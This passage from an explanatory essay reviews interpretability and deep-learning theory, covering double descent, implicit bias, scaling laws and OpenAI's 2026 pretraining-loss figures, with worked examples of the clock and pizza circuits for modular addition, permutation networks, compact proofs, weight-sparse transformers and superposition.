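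Wattenberg told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that researchers were "well ahead of where we were five years ago". He was talking about what the field can do, but the models keep changing as the field improves, which is why Amodei describes the situation as a race. In April 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but worried that powerful systems might arrive first.

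The teams have also changed their goals. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how its models work, but over the past year has moved towards research that can help with safety within 18 months. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from what they called "ambitious reverse-engineering". Lindsey mainly cites the urgency of current safety problems, and changing priorities doesn't amount to conceding that the earlier goal is impossible, but it does mean that neither team was claiming to have reached it. Amodei describes Anthropic's official target for 2027 as interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems", which Anthropic could meet while most of the model remained unexplained.

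### Who is speaking

Nearly everyone quoted above has something to gain. Amodei uses his essay partly to recruit people. He also argues in it for limits on chip exports to China and says that Anthropic hopes to profit from interpretability in industries that pay extra for explanations. Altman was defending his company's next release. Researchers who study the insides of models benefit when people believe the problem is serious and solvable.

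A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, so a sentence about what "may" decline is weak evidence that it has declined. Anthropic's filing has about 70,000 words of risk factors, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's, by Mills's count. But Anthropic also has to attract buyers, which gives it a reason to play down the risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks it played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

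Some of the quotations are poor evidence, whichever side they support. For OpenAI's view, Axios asked ChatGPT, which produced a line about lacking "human-understandable explanations" of a model's outputs and attributed it to OpenAI's researchers. A person at OpenAI then confirmed that the answer was accurate. The quotation is therefore a chatbot's statement approved by the company, and the original paper is a better source.

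Joint statements by rivals are more reassuring because they have less to do with any one company's marketing. In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which lists what remains unsolved. Wattenberg and Nanda, who both report progress, co-wrote it.

Surveys avoid the problem of hand-picked quotations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Only 20% of those who answered a question about AI systems in 2028 thought it more likely than not that users would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices.

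This forecast is about users, and a laboratory that can record every activation may know more than its customers do. Most people who publish on AI also don't specialise in interpretability, so their pessimism might reflect an outside view of the problem. However, most of them weren't selling a model, so they had less commercial reason to be optimistic.

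## Can theory explain why training works?

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training data and uses no other data. Yet large networks usually also do well on inputs outside that data, which researchers call generalisation. Belkin and Curth disagree about what theory still needs, but both want to explain generalisation.

Many image networks have more parameters than training examples and reach zero training error, but still generalise well to new data. Statisticians long had good reason to expect otherwise. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten points, including points with measurement errors, and it often swings wildly between them. This is called overfitting. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a textbook warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

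### Random labels

In a 2016 paper with "rethinking generalization" in its title, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues studied this puzzle experimentally. They trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". The networks learned these labels almost perfectly, but they could only guess the labels of new pictures, because the labels had nothing to do with what the pictures showed. With the correct labels, the same kind of network recognised new pictures well.

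This rules out explanations that depend only on capacity, meaning the range of patterns a network can fit. The capacity was the same in both cases, but the network generalised in only one. Two standard measures of capacity, the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, depend on how well a type of model can fit arbitrary labels. These networks can fit almost any labels, so guarantees based on either measure allow any error rate on new pictures. An explanation has to take account of the data and of which of the many perfect fits training finds.

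### Double descent with three thermometers

A tiny example shows how adding parameters can first cause overfitting and then cure it. Suppose a program estimates the true temperature by multiplying the reading of each available thermometer by a weight and adding up the results. It learns the weights from two days. All the readings are within one degree of the truth:

| | True temperature | A | B | C |
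|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training day 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Training day 2 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| New day | 15 | 15 | 16 | 14 |

The next table shows what happens as the program gets more thermometers, and so more parameters. When several sets of weights fit the training days equally well, the program uses the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

| Thermometers | Weights | Fit to training days | Estimate for new day | Error |
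|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | poor | 0 | 15 |
| A | 0.94 | close | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| A, B | 10, −10 | exact | −10 | 25 |
| A, B, C | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 | exact | 14.96 | 0.04 |

With two thermometers, the only exact fit is ten times the difference between their readings, which is an absurd rule. It gives the right answer on both days only because A happened to read one degree above B on the first day and two degrees above on the second. With three thermometers there are infinitely many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights is close to a plain average, which cancels out most of the errors.

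The error falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent. These readings are invented to make the jump large, but Wilson shows the same pattern in an image network as its layers get wider. The error peaks around the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous in 2019, although Wilson traces it back to at least 1989.

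### Why training finds good solutions

The example relied on a rule for choosing small weights. Gradient descent follows that rule without anyone adding it. If all the weights start at zero, each step adds a multiple of the first day's readings, (11, 10, 9), and a multiple of the second day's, (21, 19, 20), so the weights are always a blend of these two lists. Only one blend fits both days exactly, and it is also the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The absurd weights (10, −10, 0) fit just as well, but no blend produces them. Researchers call such a built-in tendency an implicit bias.

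*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues, 2026) reviews research on implicit bias in deeper networks. If a network has several layers but no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them, mathematicians can solve its training exactly under some simplifying assumptions. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. In experiments, ordinary networks similarly tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which may help them pick up the signal before the noise.

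Wilson doubts that gradient descent is the main reason trained networks generalise. He cites an experiment in which researchers chose parameters at random until they found a set with low loss. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. On this view, parameter settings that fit the data and generalise vastly outnumber those that fit the data but don't generalise, so almost any search would find a good one. Nobody could run this experiment on a large language model, because random guessing would take far too long.

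Another approach is to imagine a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer. In a very wide network, so many weights contribute to the output that each one needs to move only slightly during training. The output then changes in proportion to the changes in the weights, as it does in the thermometer program, and training becomes a form of linear regression. What matters is how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The neural tangent kernel measures this:

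K(*x*, *x*′) = ∇f(*x*) · ∇f(*x*′)

Here ∇f(*x*) lists, for each parameter, how much the output for input *x* would change if that parameter went up slightly. Multiplying the lists for two inputs entry by entry and adding the products gives the kernel K. Theorists can use the kernel and the data to accurately predict the average error on new examples for networks of this kind.

But the hidden neurons of such a network barely change during training, so it learns no features. Partly for this reason, the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Theorists later found that scaling down the final layer's output makes the weights move more, so that even an infinitely wide network learns features. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a 200-neuron network trained to imitate a three-neuron "teacher". When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with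 the teacher's three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved, so inspecting the network would not reveal the teacher's features.

A third line of work predicts the path that the weights take. If the loss is a valley with curvature *s* and the step size is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*s*. When η is 0.1 and *s* is 15, this factor is −0.5, so the weights switch sides at each step but halve their distance from the bottom. When *s* is 30, the factor is −2, so they switch sides and double their distance. The weights settle only if *s* is below 2/η, which here is 20.

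In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that real networks train right at this boundary, which they named the edge of stability. The sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction, rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. In a simple valley, training would diverge soon after the sharpness passed that value. Later work explained that real networks avoid this because, once the weights start bouncing, the bouncing moves them towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again.

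In 2025 Cohen and colleagues described the average path through the bounces, which they call a central flow. It follows the slope of the loss but also avoids high curvature, and their predicted paths closely match the training of realistic networks. This is an impressive result by the prediction test above. But it covers training in which every step uses the whole dataset, and developers train language models on a small sample at a time. Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, also say that nobody has quantitatively explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks in the first place.

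### Wilson's case against the mystery

Wilson thinks researchers have greatly exaggerated the puzzle. He accepts that the random-label result and double descent are real, but argues that neither is unique to neural networks and that long-standing theory explains both.

Wilson's main example is a curve with 150 powers of *x* and larger penalties for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line, because the penalty discourages using higher powers. If the data are pure noise, the curve uses the high powers and fits the noise exactly. This is what Zhang's networks did, and nobody finds it mysterious in the curve. Wilson calls the combination of great flexibility and a preference for simple answers a "soft inductive bias". He also reproduces the experiment with a partly mislabelled image dataset, using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method.

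The old theory includes a guarantee based on how far someone can compress the trained model. If the compressed model takes up *C* bits and there are *n* training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Suppose a network correctly labels all 50,000 of its training pictures. If it can be compressed to 5,000 bits, the formula guarantees with 95% probability that it will mislabel at most 18.7% of new pictures. If the labels are instead assigned at random from ten categories, storing them takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them cannot be compressed much below that. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which rightly guarantees nothing. Unlike the capacity measures, the formula distinguishes the two cases. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error for a real image network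 with millions of parameters.

This answers the claim that generalisation contradicts statistics well, but it is less useful for explaining why training works. The formula applies only after someone has trained the network and measured how small a file it fits into, so it can show that the network is simple but cannot explain how it became simple. Wilson wrote the penalty on high powers into his curve by hand, but nobody wrote such a penalty into a neural network. He describes why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions as a "fascinating open question".

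Wilson's simplest examples also leave out feature learning, which he says is largely what sets neural networks apart. The curve combines fixed powers of *x*, while a network learns its own features. Another oddity he lists is that researchers can train a network twice from different starting weights and then find a path between the two solutions along which the training loss stays near zero, even though the networks along that path give different answers on new inputs.

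Wilson also notes that many language models have fewer parameters than training examples. The old puzzle about having too many parameters matters less for these models than the question of what they learn from so much text.

### Scaling laws

The most useful regularity in the training of language models is one that nobody can fully explain. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, data or parameters. For computation *C*, the simplest version is:

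L(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α

Researchers measure the constants *C*₀ and α by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. Suppose α is 0.05 and a model has a loss of 2. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, reducing it to 1.78. The next tenfold increase reduces it to 1.59 and the one after that to 1.42, so each improvement is smaller than the last. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. Many versions of the law also add a constant for the part of text that no model could predict, which makes the improvements shrink faster.

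Developers can fit such a curve to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before training it. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the curve has this shape or what sets α. Candidate explanations include the structure of the data and the way networks pack features together, but no theory can yet reliably predict α for realistic networks.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not explain what a model can do, because the loss is an average over every token. If one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a new model raises its typical probability for those answers from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.0045. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model instead raised its probability for every correct token by about half a percent in relative terms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training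 perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model which never wrote the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur.

### The sudden drop of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in pretraining, the first stage of training. This gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare loss with ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", training a model to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki uses the term log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the same average loss described earlier.

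According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 37%, 40%, and 47% assigned to the right token.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that their loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

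Under a scaling law, by contrast, the loss should fall by a little less each year if developers increase computation by the same factor every year. With the invented α of 0.05, a drop from 0.91 to 0.888 takes about 1.6 times the computation, while a drop from 0.85 to 0.694 takes nearly 60 times. Either OpenAI used far more computation or it changed something that the law holds fixed.

It probably did some of both. A scaling law applies to one family of models with one training recipe, and a better recipe moves the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested recipes from 2019 to 2025 on small models. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers the default hypothesis that OpenAI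 had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research all at once. This is a plausible account of the break.

Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI used only a small sample of held-out data and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. However, he doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

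The same record shows that loss and ability are only loosely connected. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not account for this later stage.

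In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, as loss broke from its earlier trend while two broad measures of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but its forecast doesn't identify those capabilities either.

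### Is a scientific theory taking shape?

Simon and colleagues say theory can explain why training works. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics" and want it to do for training what mechanics does for moving bodies. They base their case on results like the ones above, and on methods for choosing training settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. They argue that the main obstacle is that training is complex, not that it is hidden, because researchers can record every weight at every step and repeat any experiment.

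They call current understanding "primitive" and say theory plays little role in everyday practice, where people still find most methods by trial and error. Their paper is partly an attempt to recruit people to their own field, but most of the results it cites include numerical predictions that others can check.

Others doubt that such a theory is possible, and Simon and colleagues devote a section to answering what they call common arguments against it. Stein and Raidl's claim that some of the opacity of learning may be irreducible supports this doubt. But a theory of averages could succeed even if they are right. The gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules, and Simon and colleagues want such laws for loss, sharpness and the overall shape of what a network learns. They say the theory should not try to describe everything.

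Such a theory would not describe the procedure that any particular trained network follows. Simon and colleagues leave that to mechanistic interpretability. They hope that field will become the biology of deep learning and their own will become its physics.

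## Can a small network be understood completely?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have their most complete results on tiny networks that do one mathematical task, because they know the mathematics in advance and can test every possible input.

The standard example is modular addition, which wraps around as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, so 3 + 5 gives 1 instead of 8. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. The transformer had a single block with 512 neurons, and about 227,000 parameters in total. Given two numbers, *a* and *b*, it produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

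### Addition as rotation

The network represents numbers as points on a circle. Modulo 7, each number *n* is *n* sevenths of the way round, so 3 is at 154° and 5 is at 257°. Adding the angles gives 411°, which is a full turn plus 51°. That is the position of 1, which equals 3 + 5 modulo 7.

The network has no direct way to store an angle, so it uses the angle's cosine and sine, which are the point's horizontal and vertical positions. Writing *w* for one seventh of a turn, the procedure goes like this:

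1. The network converts the inputs into cosines and sines. For 3 these are −0.90 and 0.43, and for 5 they are −0.22 and −0.97.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   For 3 and 5 the results are 0.62 and 0.78, the position of the number 1.
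3. The last layer scores every candidate answer *c* by a similar identity:

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

The network repeats all this with several frequencies. At frequency 2, each number sits twice as far round as before, so neighbours on the first circle are further apart on the second. The scores for 3 + 5 are:

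| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads its nearest rivals by 0.38. With both frequencies it leads by 1.60.

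The circle is much more crowded modulo 113, and at any single frequency the right answer leads the next-best one by only about 0.0015, which a little noise could wipe out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, where the right answer scores 1, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, that wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total and the right answer 5.

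### Putting the formula in place of the network

Nanda and colleagues first saw signs of the procedure in repeating wave patterns in the network's weights and activations. The patterns could have been a by-product of something else, so the researchers tested whether the network depended on them.

A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with that sum reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5% had apparently been slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions through which the MLP layer passes on its sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

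Few explanations of any network do this well on the replacement test, though this one's coverage is a little weaker. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those 433 with their formulas and leaving the other 79 unchanged raised the loss by only 3%.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Nanda and colleagues had shown what the MLP layer produces, but not how its neurons produce it when they can only add up inputs and cut off negative values. The newer paper argues that the neurons together carry out numerical integration, approximating the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. This explanation came almost two years after the original paper, even though the network has only one block and performs only one task.

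### What happened during training

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but still failed on most of the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022, and researchers call them grokking.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could go back and look for them in earlier versions. They found that training had three phases:

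- **Memorisation, up to pass 1,400.** The network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, from pass 1,400 to 9,400.** Performance on both seen and unseen pairs hardly changed. But removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the answers on training pairs, so the network was coming to rely on the rotation procedure.
- **Cleanup, from pass 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised answers faded and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped.

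Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking every weight a little, caused the cleanup. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so the rule favours it. Without weight decay or a similar rule, these networks did not grok. With plenty of training data, they generalised without a delay.

The general procedure was therefore largely in place before any ordinary test could detect it, which is a good argument for looking inside networks during training. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

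More recent research tries to explain how training produces these algorithms, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) still described as an open problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes the process mathematically for two-layer networks, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) tries to compute a network's final solution to a related permutation task before training begins.

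### The clock and the pizza

Within months of the 2023 paper, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that very similar networks can add by a method other than rotation. They called the rotation procedure the clock and the alternative the pizza. The pizza starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two input points.

The direction of the midpoint from the centre reveals the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are. The score for a candidate is therefore the clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

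|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factor is 0.62, so at frequency 1 the right answer scores 0.62 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.39. The method fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are different. A network can compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and when they left it with three, it got 91.4% right.

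The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs together, which an attention layer can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. When Zhong and colleagues let the attention layer respond more to the input, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock.

Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and they left most of these networks unexplained. Among transformers with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% had clean circles.

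Researchers can also easily mistake one algorithm for another. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula accounted for 81% of the variation in artificial scores that followed the pizza formula exactly, and the reverse was also true. Adding pizza terms to the clock formula improved the fit for the paper's own networks by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for scores that follow the pizza formula, so these networks used the clock algorithm.

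The differences may matter less at a higher level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions share one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the answer, and together they determine it.

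Structure can also be present but hard to see. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) mentions an earlier study which found that networks multiplying modulo a prime used every frequency in no clear pattern. The paper itself explains these networks as a clock that works on exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, but the waves appear only if one lists the numbers in order of their exponents.

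Some of this carries over to a real language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters, works out questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents numbers with waves, as the small networks do, and the paper isolates 28 neurons that contribute to them. But Llama first computes an ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than using the clock.

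### Three accounts of the same networks

Clock and pizza are different algorithms in different networks. Researchers faced a harder problem when they trained networks in the same way and disagreed about what the networks were doing. The task was to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row is always equivalent to applying one of the 120, so the network has to complete a 120-by-120 table.

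*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a generalisation of the clock. Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. According to the paper, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the result with each candidate answer. Rotation around a circle is a special case. The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and using only that part of the scores lowered the loss.

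In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one simple case, working out whether a permutation is even or odd. That depends on how many swaps the permutation takes, and combining two permutations gives an odd one when exactly one of the two is odd. This is exclusive-or again, and the networks compute it with neurons much like those in the nine-number example.

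For everything else, Stander and colleagues argued that neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets. One such set contains every permutation that sends object 1 to place 5. A neuron's two inputs cancel out when the combined permutation belongs to that neuron's set, and the 25 pairings of an object with a place are enough to identify any permutation. If so, ReLU loses useful information by cutting off negative values, and replacing it with the absolute value should help. The loss fell when they tried this, which the matrix account doesn't predict. They still warned that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation, even in a setting this simple.

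A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had found real properties of the neurons but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. The new account is easiest to picture with four objects, one at each corner of a tetrahedron, where every permutation becomes a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. With five objects, the network uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions and assigns neurons to each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

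This explained why networks learned one family of matrices far more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The family learned less often needs at least ten points, and so at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence that the account was right, although the tests could have shown that it was wrong.

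### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so they used one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The test is to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. Running the network on every input would prove this, but that proof is long and requires no understanding. Someone who understands the network should be able to write a shorter proof by checking a simplified version and then calculating how far the real network could differ from it. The proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible.

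Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The mechanism is simple. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network copies whatever gets the most weight. They wrote 102 kinds of proof, which used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

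| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves small errors in several parts of the network. In practice these errors do not build up much, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so the proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues consider this a central obstacle, and it would presumably get worse with every added layer.

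Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 of the permutation networks. Proofs based on the coset account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of them. Proofs based on the newer account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to test every input, but guaranteed nothing for most of the rest. When the team inspected these failures, they found that many of the networks did not fit their explanation. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, a smaller claim than either earlier team made but better supported. A proof may also fail because the person who wrote it made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, so a failed proof does not refute an explanation.

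People have written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck for larger models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a related goal, which is to find circuits automatically and with provable guarantees.

### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections to trace.

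The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right choice. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to where the quoted text ends. Freezing everything outside such circuits at its average value left performance on the task intact, while freezing the circuits themselves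 ruined it.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. But a long list dilutes the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause the complete model to make mistakes, and they did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a surprising mistake is a much harder test of an explanation than fitting known behaviour.

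Gao and colleagues explained only parts of their models. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took roughly one researcher-day. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the explanation uses only nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by examining weights one at a time, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which it does not find in ordinary models.

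Sparse models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore also tried to interpret a small ordinary transformer by training a sparse model alongside it, with extra layers that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to look like the one for single marks, and translated that change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

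## Can a large language model be explained in parts?

Gao and colleagues could follow a single neuron because almost all of its connections were zero. In ordinary language models, most neurons respond to the incoherent mixtures that Amodei described. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

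Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. They make it hard to explain a model one neuron at a time, because an active neuron could mean any of several things. Many researchers therefore turned first to patterns of activation across many neurons and later to pieces of the weights.

### Three features in two dimensions

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks learn to do this. Each feature is represented by a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations across all the neurons, rather than by its own neuron.

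Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to record three features of a text: whether it contains Arabic, DNA sequences or Hebrew. Only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions. If the three features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement spaces them evenly around a circle, like the corners of a triangle:

Arabic = (1, 0)
DNA = (−0.5, 0.87)
Hebrew = (−0.5, −0.87)

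To store a text, the network adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it multiplies the two stored numbers by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. Elhage and colleagues write this as:

*h* = *Wx*
*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of features, the columns of *W* are their directions, *h* is the stored pair of numbers and *x*′ is the recovered list. The bias *b* is zero in this example.

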